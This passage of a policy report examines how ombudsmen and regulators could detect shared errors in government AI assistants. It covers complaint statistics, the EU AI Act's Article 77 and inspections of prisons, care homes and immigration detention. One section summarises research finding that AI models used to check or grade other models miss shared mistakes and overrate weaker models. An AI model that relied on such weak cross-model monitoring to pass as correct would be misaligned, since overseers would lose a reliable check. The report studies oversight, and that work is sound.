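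If officials answer separately and their mistakes are independent, the variance in the number of wrong answers is *np*(1 − *p*), where *n* is the number of people and *p* the chance of an error. With 10,000 people and a 2% chance of error, the standard deviation is 14, so the number of wrong answers will nearly always fall between about 170 and 230. If a single fault determines every answer, the variance is *n*²*p*(1 − *p*) and the standard deviation is 1,400. There is then a 98% chance that nobody gets a wrong answer and a 2% chance that everyone does.

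Most real cases lie between these extremes. If ρ is the correlation between any two people's errors, the variance is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ], so even a tiny correlation has a large effect when *n* is large.

| Relationship between errors | Average number of wrong answers | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 200 | 14 |
| Slightly correlated (ρ = 0.01) | 200 | 141 |
| Fully shared (ρ = 1) | 200 | 1,400 |

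Officials also make shared mistakes, because they have the same training and manuals. The Dutch benefits office applied its all-or-nothing rule to everybody, and no chatbot was involved. An assistant may also answer two wordings of the same question differently. But among thousands of officials, some will usually know the exception to a rule or ask a colleague, and their disagreement can expose the fault. An assistant with a faulty instruction has no colleagues to disagree with it, though its operator can correct the answer for everyone at once.

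Staff who work with a system can also provide evidence. In October 2026 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that an Australian government department had run its aged-care assessments unreasonably. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that assessors could not change an automated result even when they thought it clinically inappropriate. Letting assessors change results would help the person concerned, and the department would be able to detect a shared error from repeated changes in similar cases before many people complained. The government expects to introduce a review process for exceptional circumstances in January 2027.

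### Using a second model as a check

Extra copies of the same language model can add little. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), ten copies of a small model bet on answers to questions about common misconceptions. Their errors had a correlation (ρ) of about 0.70. By the formula *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ), the ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Together they did no better than one copy. The choice of questions may have inflated the correlation, but training models to give answers that people prefer also increased it, from 0.56 to 0.80 in one comparison.

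A model with one fault will not necessarily be wrong about everything. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when the model drew each answer independently. A link appeared when the questions shared a random seed, which fixes the model's chance choices, or had the same worked examples in the prompt. A government assistant gets the same instructions before every question, so a bad instruction might cause errors on several topics, though Ali did not test this. A fault in one source page is more likely to affect a single topic, and an overall count of complaints could easily miss it.

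An overseer who has another company's model check the assistant's answers may miss such faults, because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The errors of more accurate models matched more often, even across companies. Models used as graders tended to overrate less accurate models because they marked shared mistakes as correct. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found error correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between models from three companies on 568 forecasting questions, though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

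Choosing a second model that differs from the first could help. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured differences in the writing patterns of 38 models. The most different pairs still agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, but the excess was about half that of the most similar pairs. An office could therefore use such a second model to sort complaints or flag suspicious answers, but people who know the benefit rules should also read some of the answers it passes.

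### How 20 complaints can reveal a fault

Suppose a faulty answer about Pension Credit harms 2,000 people in a month and 1% of them complain. An ombudsman who normally receives 100 complaints a month about the benefits agency now receives 120. If ordinary complaints arrive independently, the standard deviation of the monthly count is the square root of the average, or 10, so the increase is two standard deviations. Chance alone would produce a month that busy about once every three years, so a manager might reasonably do nothing.

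If staff code complaints by topic and cause, the same 20 complaints stand out. A category for the assistant's answers about Pension Credit might normally get four complaints a month, with a standard deviation of two. The extra 20 bring it to 24, ten standard deviations above normal. With an alarm set at three standard deviations, the fault would trigger it in this category after harming about 600 people, compared with 3,000 in the overall total.

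Narrow categories can produce many false alarms. An office watching 50 of them, each averaging four complaints a month, would get two or three false alarms a month with a threshold of two standard deviations, and about five a year with a threshold of three. Narrow categories also require staff to file complaints consistently. If staff spread the 20 evenly over four categories of this size, each count rises only to nine, or 2.5 standard deviations above normal. Staff using an older set of codes might well do this, recording some complaints as "delay", others as "wrong advice" and none as involving the assistant.

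Complaints also come in waves after a tax deadline or a television report, so the square-root rule underestimates normal variation. Comparing each month with the same month in earlier years would help, as would setting a low threshold for a quick check and a much higher one for a formal investigation. The NSW Ombudsman's *Casebook January 2026* (2026) reports 8,492 actionable complaints and four completed investigations of maladministration in the second half of 2025. An office that completes so few investigations cannot open one for every alarm, but one employee could do a quick check by putting the suspect question to the assistant 60 times in an afternoon.

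### People who never find out

The 1% complaint rate is probably too high for some faults. The shopkeeper learns that the chatbot was wrong when the IRS rejects her request as late, but the widow decided not to apply for Pension Credit, so she gets no rejection letter. If one in 20 people in her position later finds out, and 1% of those complain, there will be one complaint for every 2,000 people affected. Nobody will notice one more complaint in a category that normally gets four.

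Complaints therefore reveal some mistakes more than others. If an assistant wrongly tells people that they qualify for a benefit, many will apply, be refused and complain. If it wrongly suggests that they don't qualify, most will give up without applying or complaining. An agency that judged its assistant by the number of complaints would have a reason to prefer wrongly discouraging people, which also costs it less in benefits.

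Even people who discover the assistant's error may do so months later, after the operator has changed the assistant. Unless they or the operator kept the conversation, the office may be unable to confirm what happened. The Taxpayer Advocate's unit has a category for reports that might reveal a systemic problem but lack enough evidence, and complaints about a chatbot that stores nothing could often fall into it.

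### The rise in complaints written with AI

AI tools are also changing who complains and what they write. Complaints to the European Ombudsman rose from 2,264 in 2024 to 3,490 in 2025, which the office attributes partly to AI tools that recommend it (European Ombudsman, 2026). Inquiries rose more slowly, from 415 to 492, and so fell from 18 to 14 per 100 complaints. The office has since tried to reduce complaints about subjects outside its remit.

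Complaints to the UK Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025, according to *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* ("AI agents are swamping public services with their requests") (Сизов, 2026). The Scottish ombudsman received a record 6,500 complaints in 2025–26, 31% more than the year before, according to the international association of ombudsmen (IOI, 2026).

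Chatbots are unlikely to be the only cause of growing demand for government services. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) examined 2,288 services in 12 countries and found 84 cases, in 11 jurisdictions, where demand had grown or become more complex and a credible source blamed AI. Government officials blamed AI in 58 of these cases. But officials can be wrong about the cause, only 25 cases had figures over time, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed. The study therefore makes no claim about how much of the growth AI caused or how common such surges are.

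Requests had become longer or more complex in 90% of the cases and more numerous in 60%. In 87%, people were using AI to write text and handling the rest of the process themselves. Schmitz said in an interview that most cases involved people claiming something they were entitled to, which suggests that the old procedures had kept many of them from claiming it.

Ombudsmen also report both benefits and problems when people use AI to write complaints. In October 2026 the New South Wales Ombudsman published a paper on the conflict between making it easier to complain and coping with the extra work. Earlier research for the office tested an AI tool that helps people write complaints, and the office reported the largest improvements among people who speak English as a second language. The office says in *Using AI tools for complaints* that it assesses complaints the same way whether or not people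 used AI.

New Zealand's Office of the Ombudsman published guidance the same month. *Ombudsman's office releases new guidance on official information* (2026) says AI can help people express their concerns but can also make a complaint too complex, dwell on minor details or cite laws that do not exist. Investigators then take longer to find out what the person wants.

### Keeping the signal without keeping people out

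A rise in complaints makes a shared error easier to find if complaints about the error rise in the same proportion. If AI doubled both the ordinary complaints and those about the faulty answer, the Pension Credit category would get 40 extra complaints against a baseline of eight, which is 14 standard deviations above normal, compared with ten before. The error becomes harder to find if only the irrelevant complaints multiply, or if staff no longer have time to read and code complaints. The Taxpayer Advocate's unit had both problems in 2022, before AI-written complaints were common.

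AI could also create false alarms. If a popular chatbot gave thousands of people the same mistaken idea about a benefit, an ombudsman would see a sudden cluster of complaints even though the agency had done nothing wrong. Similar wording in the complaints would be poor evidence of a common fault at the agency, since one chatbot may have written them all. The ombudsman would need to check what the agency or its assistant had told each person.

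Fees, limits on submissions or compulsory appointments would quickly reduce the number of complaints, and governments had already used some kind of barrier in 14 of the 84 cases. But Schmitz and colleagues point out that such barriers particularly deter poorer people and those who struggle with digital services. They would probably stop more people like the widow from complaining than people with a lawyer, and might do little to shorten the complaints that remain.

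A milder remedy is to ask better questions at intake. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) encourages agencies to offer complainants a prompt they can use to have an AI tool write a simple, clear complaint stating what happened and what they want. A form for complaints about a government assistant could also ask for the date, the question and a copy of the answer, though agencies would still accept complaints from people who have none of these. The European Ombudsman has explored using AI to summarise large documents. A similar tool could summarise complaints and suggest codes for them, provided staff regularly checked its output against the full text.

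mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) proposes using one person's case to help others, so that they no longer need to ask. An ombudsman who confirmed a faulty answer could publish the correction and tell the agency to contact everyone it can identify. This would reduce the number of complaints by removing the reason for them, and might reach some people who did not know they had lost anything.

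### Sampling conversations as well

Reading a random sample of conversations can find faults that users never notice, but sampling from all of an assistant's conversations is inefficient. With 50,000 conversations a day, the 2,000 bad answers make up only 0.13% of a month's total, and a random sample of 300 has about a one-in-three chance of including any of them. If 60,000 of the month's conversations concern Pension Credit, a random sample of 300 from those would include about ten. Reading all 300 would take 25 hours at five minutes each.

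Reviewing a sample of conversations also gives an error rate, which complaints cannot do because nobody knows how many people were misled but did not complain. But sampling requires stored conversations and reviewers who know the rules, and it does not show what people did next. A complaint may reveal that someone lost a year's benefit, or describe a fault that no reviewer had thought to look for.

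An office could take most of its samples from topics that attract complaints and reserve some for topics that attract hardly any. The latter should include benefits where an incomplete answer would make people give up on claiming. If the 300 conversations about Pension Credit contained ten bad answers and the office had received only one complaint, it would know not to take a lack of complaints about similar benefits as evidence that the answers were good.

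## Rights bodies' powers under the EU AI Act

An ombudsman who suspects a shared error still has to see the assistant's files and run tests on it. The office's powers may not extend to a private supplier, and few offices have staff who could run the tests. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, partly addresses both problems. Article 77 lets certain public bodies obtain documents about AI systems and ask a regulator to organise tests. In July 2026 the EU amended that article and postponed most of the duties that would produce the documents.

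### Documents first, then a test

A body qualifies under Article 77 if it supervises or enforces obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination. Each member state decides which of its bodies qualify and publishes a list of these "rights bodies".

The Act's main enforcers are market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that check whether products comply with EU law. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, a rights body sends its request to one of these regulators. The rights body can ask for any information or documentation created or kept under the Act that it needs for its work. If necessary, the regulator must get the material from the provider, which developed the system or launched it under its own name, or from the deployer, which uses it. An agency that commissions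 an assistant and puts its own name on it will normally be both provider and deployer.

If a system is high-risk and the documents are not enough to establish whether anyone has broken EU law on fundamental rights, the rights body can send the regulator a reasoned request to test the system. The regulator must organise the test within a "reasonable time" and involve the rights body closely. The consolidated text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets no number of days.

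A rights body cannot use Article 77 to run the test itself, suspend the system, order changes or fine anyone. But if the regulator finds that a system breaks the Act, it can give the operator up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw the system, and can restrict it if the operator does nothing.

Rights bodies must also protect any trade secrets, including source code, that they obtain this way. An ombudsman relies heavily on published reports and might therefore have to leave some of the best evidence out of them.

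### What changed in July 2026

The original Article 77 required a rights body to inform the regulator when it requested documents, which implied that it would usually approach the provider or the agency directly. Under the amended version, requests go through the regulator. This could reduce the work for a small rights body, because the regulator has to chase missing files. A supplier that gives the regulator misleading information also risks a fine, although each member state decides to what extent public bodies can be fined. The officials who misled the Australian ombudsman about Robodebt risked much less.

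But the regulator may belong to the government that runs the assistant. Hungary's market surveillance authority is the Minister for Enterprise Development, according to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act. The Act requires these regulators to be impartial, but a rights body there investigating one ministry's assistant would still have to ask another minister for the files. The amending law preserves any power a rights body has under national law to go directly to the operator, so an ombudsman who can already see an agency's documents keeps that access.

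The amendment also removed the words that limited document requests to Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. On its face, the Act now lets a rights body request documents about any AI system. This may make little practical difference, because the Act requires very few documents for systems that are not high-risk, and a rights body can still request tests only of high-risk systems.

The main duties for Annex III systems will begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. A system already in use by then must meet them only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launched an assistant in November 2027 could therefore run it for nearly three years without meeting the duties, which gives agencies a reason to launch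 early. The delay may be shorter for generative assistants if replacing the underlying model, which operators often do, counts as a significant change.

### The duties that supply information

The fundamental rights impact assessment would probably be the most useful document for an ombudsman. Article 27 requires public bodies to complete one before they use most kinds of high-risk system. They must describe how they will use the system, which groups it will affect, what harm those people could suffer and how staff will oversee it, and then send the results to the regulator. An ombudsman could use the assessment to check whether, before the launch, the agency had considered people who might miss out on a benefit. The amending law sensibly lets agencies refer to their data protection assessments to avoid repeating themselves, but those assessments may not cover such people.

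An ombudsman would learn from registrations which systems exist. Auditors in Estonia and Australia struggled to find this out. Providers must register most Annex III systems in an EU database, and public bodies must register their use of them. A provider that considers its Annex III system too minor to be high-risk must still register it, in less detail, and keep a written assessment.

Under Article 73, providers must report serious incidents involving high-risk systems to the regulator, normally within 15 days. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law on fundamental rights, and the regulator must inform rights bodies of these breaches. But providers can only report incidents they notice, and a user who gives up on a benefit after a bad answer leaves no obvious sign of an incident.

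Anyone who believes that someone has broken the Act can complain to the regulator under Article 85. The regulator must take the complaint into account, but the article does not entitle the complainant to a decision or a remedy. If an agency bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly harms someone, that person can demand under Article 86 that the agency explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

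Articles 77, 85 and 86 have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that define high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, so the test requests, incident reports and explanations that depend on them probably have little or no effect yet.

### Who is on the lists

Member states had to publish their lists by 2 November 2024. Euronews (2025) reported that Italy and Hungary still had not done so in May 2025. By June 2026 all 27 had lists, and the Future of Life Institute's figures add up to 213 bodies. The table gives five examples, with details from the institute, the Law Society of Ireland's *Nine bodies to supervise EU’s AI Act*, the Spanish AI regulator AESIA and Digital Austria's *Artificial Intelligence*.

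| Country | Bodies on the list | Ombudsmen | Others include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 9 | General, children's, defence forces, and financial services and pensions | Data Protection Commission, Human Rights and Equality Commission |
| Spain | 20 | Defensor del Pueblo | Data protection agency, labour inspectorate |
| Austria | 19 | Ombudsman Board | Data protection authority |
| Latvia | 1 | Ombudsman | – |
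| Hungary | 1 | – | Data protection authority |

The European Ombudsman has a similar position towards the EU's own institutions. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which is the market surveillance authority for those institutions, has included the Ombudsman on its list of rights bodies.

A country can list many rights bodies without giving them much access. In mid-June 2026, six countries (Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece) had not appointed any market surveillance authority under the Act. Their 62 rights bodies, 29% of the 213 listed, had no regulator to send a request to. Another 12 countries had only partly settled who their regulators would be.

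Data protection authorities are often better placed than ombudsmen to get an AI system tested. In Denmark and Malta, the data protection authority is also a market surveillance authority, so for some systems the same office can both request a test and organise it.

### New powers without new money

The Act requires member states to give their market surveillance authorities adequate money, staff and technical resources. The amending law contains a similar commitment for the AI Office, which enforces the Act for the European Commission, but Article 77 contains none for rights bodies.

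The Irish Ombudsman for Children's Office, which investigates complaints about how public bodies treat children, describes what these powers mean for a small office in *General Scheme of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). This submission to a parliamentary committee, dated 13 April, concerns the government's outline of a bill to apply the Act in Ireland. The office expects to receive descriptions of a system's architecture and training data, but says that without expertise it might not recognise what is significant in them or be able to justify requesting a test. It would need legal staff to draft requests, technical training, and people to deal with regulators in many sectors. Ireland has 15 market surveillance authorities and nine rights bodies, so there are 135 possible pairings of an authority with a rights body.

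The outline provided no extra money for this. It also left rights bodies out of the regulators' cooperation forum and gave them no access to the technical experts at Ireland's planned AI office. The children's ombudsman asked for all three, along with a support programme and compulsory guidelines on requesting tests.

The office also wanted the bill to state clearly that regulators must tell rights bodies about serious incidents, and to set a deadline for doing so. The Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission raised similar concerns, according to the submission. The Act, which applies directly in Ireland, already requires this notification for incidents involving fundamental rights. The deadline would therefore be the more valuable addition, because a late report may concern a version of the assistant that is no longer in use.

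While the Act was still a draft, the European Ombudsman expected a shortage of AI experts to affect ombudsmen too (*Closing note on the Strategic Initiative concerning the impact of artificial intelligence*). The European Data Protection Supervisor has had more success with staffing. In *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*, Wiewiórowski (2026) told members of the European Parliament that he had set up a separate AI unit, partly with new staff that Parliament had helped to fund. However, that money was for his work as a regulator.

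### One complaint about two assistants

Suppose an EU country has a benefit with the same rules as Pension Credit, and its benefits agency launches an AI assistant in 2028. In 2029 the 72-year-old widow complains to the national ombudsman that the assistant put her off applying.

In one version of the case, the assistant asked about her age and income and told her that she probably would not qualify. Annex III includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, so this assistant is probably high-risk. The agency might claim the exemption for systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. That exemption does not cover systems that profile people, for example by using their personal data to evaluate their finances, as this one seems to do. The agency could still argue that an anonymous user's answers are not personal data.

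The ombudsman could ask the regulator for the impact assessment and the provider's test results. Suppose she learns from them that none of the 500 test cases involved a disability benefit. This might explain the bad answer, but it wouldn't establish that anyone had broken the law on fundamental rights. She could then request a test comparing the answers given to people with and without a disability benefit. If the assistant wrongly discouraged the disabled users far more often, that would be evidence of discrimination, and the regulator could require the agency to correct the system.

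In the other version, the assistant only explained the rules and left out the exceptions to the threshold. It did not evaluate anyone's eligibility, so it is probably not high-risk. In that case, the agency's main duty under the Act is to make sure users know they are dealing with AI. The widow loses the same amount in both versions, but the ombudsman's position is very different.

| What the ombudsman could use | Assistant that assesses eligibility | Assistant that explains the rules |
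|---|---|---|
| Impact assessment | Yes | None required |
| Entry in the EU database | Yes | Probably none |
| Incident reports | Yes, if the provider notices a breach | None required |
| Test by the regulator | Yes, if the documents leave a possible breach of fundamental rights unresolved | No |
| Explanation of a decision | Only if the agency made one | No |
| Complaint to the regulator | Yes, about any breach of the Act | Yes, but mainly about failure to disclose the AI |
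| Her own national powers | Yes | Yes |

The regulator could act if the agency hid that the assistant explaining the rules was AI, but probably not if an answer left out an exception. The Act lets regulators demand changes to a system that complies with it and still endangers people's rights, but only if the system is high-risk. The ombudsman would have to demand the assistant's instructions from the agency under national law and treat the incomplete answer much like a misleading leaflet. A data protection authority might also help if the assistant had misused personal data. Wiewiórowski points out that these authorities keep their full powers over systems that are not high-risk.

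The Act has gaps even for the assistant that assesses eligibility. The widow never applied, so the agency can say that it made no decision and owes her no explanation. If the assistant misled everyone equally, the ombudsman might find maladministration but no breach of fundamental rights, and so have weak grounds for a test. The right to good administration in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights applies to the EU's own institutions, not to national agencies.

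An agency also has some control over how its assistant is classified, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, publicity and technical documents. An agency could write that its assistant "does not assess eligibility" and then let it tell individual users whether they are likely to qualify. Its publicity may contradict that description. If Britain were in the EU, the British government's sample question, "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?", would be evidence against such a claim. An ombudsman who had collected transcripts of an assistant judging users' eligibility could send them to the regulator. The regulator can reclassify a system if its provider wrongly claimed an exemption, and can fine the provider if it did so to avoid the rules.

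### How much the powers add

The Irish children's ombudsman considers the power to request documents a meaningful improvement because the office could use it without first receiving a complaint or opening a preliminary examination. Ombudsmen who already open investigations on their own initiative would gain less from this. They would benefit mainly from access to suppliers' documents, because private companies build much of the technology and national law may not give an ombudsman any power over them. The right to request a test could be even more useful to an office with no engineers, since the regulator has to organise the test.

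However, the power to request tests does not cover assistants that only give information, the kind that governments have found easiest to launch. The duties that the rest of the regime depends on are a year away for new AI systems and may be more than three years away for existing ones. An office without technical staff may never request a test, because it must first study the documents and explain why they are not enough.

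The objection about money is easier to answer than the one about scope. The regulator could employ a few experts for all the rights bodies to consult, which would cost much less than hiring an engineer for each of Ireland's nine bodies. Widening the scope might not require another change to EU law. The children's ombudsman argues that member states can go further than the Act, and a national law could probably let an ombudsman ask the same regulator to test any assistant that a public body offers.

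## Oversight in prisons, care homes and immigration detention

A regulator can test a public website's AI assistant from its own office, but an assistant on a tablet in a prison or care home is harder to check because the institution controls the device and the user cannot leave. Ordinary complaint handling also works badly in these places, so ombudsmen and inspectors use other methods.

### Why complaints fail in closed institutions

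Suppose the 72-year-old widow now lives in a care home, where a night worker handles her roughly. She needs that worker's help to reach the toilet, so complaining could make her nights worse. A prisoner who complains about an officer may worry about losing his prison job or getting a bad parole report. Someone in immigration detention may fear that a complaint will harm his case. The government may also deport him before anyone investigates.

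The institution also controls most ways of complaining. Prison staff can open ordinary letters and record calls, which prisoners in England and Wales pay for by the minute. Adrian Usher, the Prisons and Probation Ombudsman, writes in his *Annual Report 2025 to 2026* (2026) that he still finds cases of prisoners who killed themselves with no credit on their phone accounts.

His office received 5,226 complaints that year, of which only four concerned immigration removal centres. So few complaints might mean that the centres resolve most problems themselves, or that the people in them are afraid to complain or do not know how.

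### Visits, interviews and private letters

Inspectors who arrive unannounced see a place before its staff can tidy it up. In January 2026, inspectors from the US homeland security inspector general's office made an unannounced visit to a Florida immigration detention centre known as "Alligator Alcatraz". They found a small metal enclosure that had held detainees, reportedly for up to two hours at a time, according to Human Rights Watch's *Oversight Reports Echo HRW Findings on US Immigration Abuses* (2026). The inspector general published the findings in September, after the centre had closed.

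Private interviews let people speak without staff listening, but staff can still see who went into the room. Inspectors can protect a complainant by interviewing many people, which also finds more problems. If six of a home's 60 residents have suffered the same mistreatment, interviewing ten residents chosen at random will miss all six about a third of the time, while interviewing 20 will do so only 8% of the time.

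Protected correspondence means that staff may not read letters or listen to calls to an overseer. This protection depends on staff following the rule. In September 2026 a federal judge issued a permanent injunction over holding rooms in New York run by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Opinion Granting Permanent Injunction and Certifying Class* (2026) lists ways ICE had disobeyed the court's earlier orders, including a failure to provide confidential legal calls. An agency could similarly fail to provide confidential calls to an ombudsman.

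Overseers can also inspect without waiting for a complaint, which matters most for people who cannot make one.

### National preventive bodies

The Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture, in force since 2006, turns these tools into treaty obligations. Each country that joins must set up one or more independent bodies, called national preventive mechanisms, to visit places of detention regularly. These bodies can choose which places to visit, choose whom to interview in private, and see information about how each institution treats people. The state may not punish anyone for talking to them. It must consider and discuss their recommendations but does not have to follow them. The United States has not joined.

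New Zealand joined the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture in 2007, and its Chief Ombudsman is one of the bodies that inspect places of detention under the treaty. In December 2024 Peter Boshier, then Chief Ombudsman, published *Report on an examination of the Prisoners of Extreme Risk Unit*. The unit, at Auckland Prison, held 13 of the country's roughly 10,000 prisoners, including the man who attacked two Christchurch mosques in 2019. Boshier found prolonged solitary confinement there and called the overall treatment cruel, inhuman and degrading.

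The Department of Corrections said that some of the unit's prisoners had shown they were capable of extreme violence and that others had abused staff, including by making death threats against them and their families. Boshier accepted that some had committed serious crimes, but noted that the unit had also housed people convicted of non-violent offences and others awaiting trial. The department accepted his recommendations to end prolonged solitary confinement and guarantee humane treatment, but rejected the one that would have taken the unit away from the directorate running it.

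The department's own inspectorate had reported on the unit four months earlier. RNZ's *Prisoners held in solitary confinement for 900 days, report finds* (2024) noted that the international limit on solitary confinement is 15 days, and that this was the inspectorate's first inspection of the unit, which opened in 2019. The department's own inspectors therefore found much of the problem before the Ombudsman did. The Ombudsman added a judgement under the torture convention and demanded a change in who was in charge.

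According to *Torture In Our Prisons*, a lawyers' statement on Scoop, the Ombudsman found that footage and records of staff using force had been destroyed. An overseer of an AI assistant would face the same risk if the institution held the only copy of the conversations.

Boshier's report on secure aged care, published in March 2025, shows that inspections can find problems when nobody complains. He drew on visits to 148 facilities between 2021 and 2024. In the vast majority, at least one resident had no legal basis for being there, and in a few facilities almost half the residents had none, according to the Office of the Ombudsman's *Chief Ombudsman releases report into secure aged care facilities*. A resident with dementia would be unlikely to notice a missing legal document, and relatives who had arranged the placement might have no reason to check for one.

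Some staff also failed to recognise restraint, such as leaving a resident in a reclining chair she could not get out of. A small minority of staff and managers thought that residents with dementia were incapable of complaining. Those employees would be poorly suited to deciding which complaints reach an ombudsman.

### An ombudsman who follows the resident's wishes

The US Long-Term Care Ombudsman Program gives residents more control. Under the Older Americans Act, every state must have an ombudsman for nursing homes and similar facilities. The ombudsman's staff and volunteers visit residents and take up their complaints. They act as advocates, while other state officials carry out formal inspections and impose penalties.

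The ombudsman's representative first discusses a problem privately with the resident, regardless of who reported it. He asks what outcome she wants and whether she agrees to an investigation. He generally cannot reveal her identity or look at her records without her consent, and he judges success mainly by whether she is satisfied. If she cannot give consent, he normally turns to the person who legally represents her. If no one legally represents her, or he has good reason to think that person is acting against her interests, he can act to protect her himself.

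Suppose the widow, now in an American nursing home, dislikes being woken at five but does not want staff to know she complained. The representative could ask several residents about their mornings and then raise the subject with the manager without naming anyone. If only she is woken at five, this will not hide her identity, and she may prefer to drop the matter.

A care home resident has more control over what an ombudsman discloses than a taxpayer has over what a local taxpayer advocate tells the IRS, because the advocate makes that decision. But if a resident is too frightened to consent to disclosure, a dangerous worker may stay in the job, which is one reason to have inspectors as well.

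### A prison ombudsman in England and Wales

The Prisons and Probation Ombudsman investigates complaints from prisoners, people on probation and immigration detainees. It also investigates deaths in custody, whether or not a relative asks. Prisoners must normally use the prison's own complaints procedure first, so the staff they are complaining about may learn of the complaint before the ombudsman does.

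The office completed 2,150 complaint investigations in 2025–26 and found for the complainant in 31% of them. About a third concerned property, such as belongings lost during a transfer, and the office upheld just over half of those. Usher argues that prisons have too little incentive to settle complaints early, and that his office should not have to spend public money examining the same facts again. The office sent 95 cases back to the institutions, which resolved 65 of them.

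The ombudsman also began investigating 455 deaths, including 84 that were self-inflicted. These investigations do not depend on anyone being willing to complain, but they come too late to help the person who died. Investigators also cannot assume that the prison's records are accurate. According to Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2025), the ombudsman's previous annual report identified widespread falsification of records, especially those on monitoring prisoners at risk of suicide or self-harm.

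The Justice Secretary, whose department is responsible for the prisons, appoints the ombudsman and reappointed Usher in February 2026. This arrangement falls well short of the Venice Principles. Usher has nonetheless criticised the prison service, including for having no independent body to investigate its staff's conduct.

### The cuts to US detention oversight

Congress created the Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman in 2019, within the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) but separate from ICE. It could take individual complaints and visit facilities unannounced, and before the cuts it received about 11,000 complaints a year, according to *Denouncing Into the Void* (Cuéllar Torres, Horan and Isacson, 2026).

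The ombudsman's inspections produced very different results from ICE's. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) compared them in *Immigration Detention* (2025), which covers fiscal years 2022 to 2024. ICE's own inspectors gave a passing grade in 238 of 241 inspections, while the ombudsman found that 31 of 33 facilities had broken the standard under investigation. These rates are not directly comparable, because the ombudsman went where there was already a complaint or concern and checked only that issue. A facility could pass ICE's inspection overall and still fail on the issue a detainee had complained about.

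On 21 March 2025 DHS announced that it would close this office, its civil rights office and a second ombudsman's office, which helped people with immigration applications. Michigan Public's *DHS blames funding lapse for shutdown of internal detention oversight* (2026) reported that DHS called them "internal adversaries that slow down operations". Four of the six facility operators GAO interviewed said that inspections take up staff time, but all six said that inspections by several bodies had benefits.

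Three non-profit groups sued. On 23 May 2025 DHS said it would keep the offices. That day the judge refused to block the dismissals of more than 300 employees, but ordered DHS to post notices that the offices remained open. In July the court denied a preliminary injunction as moot, and in March 2026 it declined to reconsider, according to Democracy Forward's *Challenging the Department of Homeland Security's Abolishment of Three Key Civil Rights*. The groups had asked for a final ruling in January 2026. As of June, Public Citizen's *Kennedy Human Rights Center v. Mullin*, a case summary by one of the organisations representing them, listed no decision.

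By then the detention ombudsman's staff had fallen from 118 to five, and the civil rights office's from 147 to about 40, according to court records cited in the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* entry on the dismissals. At 11,000 complaints a year, the ombudsman's caseload would have risen from about 93 per employee to 2,200. The ombudsman's office stopped inspecting in January 2026 after it received no appropriation, and in May it was winding down. DHS blamed Congress for the closure, although the funding law did not require it. In November 2026 GAO still listed the office's inspections as stopped.

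ICE also cut its inspections, from 194 in the 2024 fiscal year to 102 in 2025, according to Bureaucracy Times' *ICE Loosened Inspections and Dropped a Funding Safeguard as Detention Grew 52%* (2026). Facilities that had received two visits a year now get one a year, or one every two years if they also hold other prisoners, and the smallest inspect themselves. ICE said in a memo that the change would reduce the burden on operators and make it easier to find detention space. GAO's *Immigration Detention*, a November 2026 follow-up, criticised ICE for not using evidence to assess how the changes affected conditions.

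POGO's *Inside ICE's Broken System for Inspecting Detention Facilities* points out that the share of facilities ICE rated "Superior" has nearly tripled since 2024. But the share had fallen by 61% in the two years before, so the increase only brought it back to roughly its 2022 level.

The rise in deaths is more worrying. *ICE detention deaths jump ninefold as watchdog flags medical care* (Hanson, 2026) reports that four people died in ICE detention in the 2023 fiscal year and 36 in the first 11 months of 2026. The average number of detainees rose from about 28,000 to 63,400, so the annual death rate roughly quadrupled. GAO did not examine why people died, and more detainees now have complex medical needs. The figures therefore do not show that weaker oversight caused the deaths, but the higher death rate makes this a bad time to have fewer inspectors.

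### Recorded calls, tablets and AI

US prison phone companies already use AI to monitor prisoners. In December 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that one of them, Securus, had trained a model on years of prisoners' calls and was piloting it to scan calls, texts and emails for signs of planned crimes. Such a system might prevent a murder, but prisoners who know about it may say less about their guards.

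Mistakes about which calls are private can be serious. In 2015 The Intercept obtained records of about 70 million Securus calls and found at least 14,000 recordings of calls between prisoners and lawyers. Securus said it had seen no evidence that it had recorded such calls without the parties' knowledge.

Many US prisons also provide tablets for messages, books and education. In 2021, Amazon introduced a version of its Alexa voice assistant that residents of senior living communities can use to contact staff. Call monitoring is much better documented than assistants that answer detained people's questions about their rights, and none of the inspections described above tested such an assistant. The table therefore contains proposals based on how these institutions work.

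| Existing tool | Equivalent for an AI assistant |
|---|---|
| Unannounced visit | Test questions on devices the inspector picks that day |
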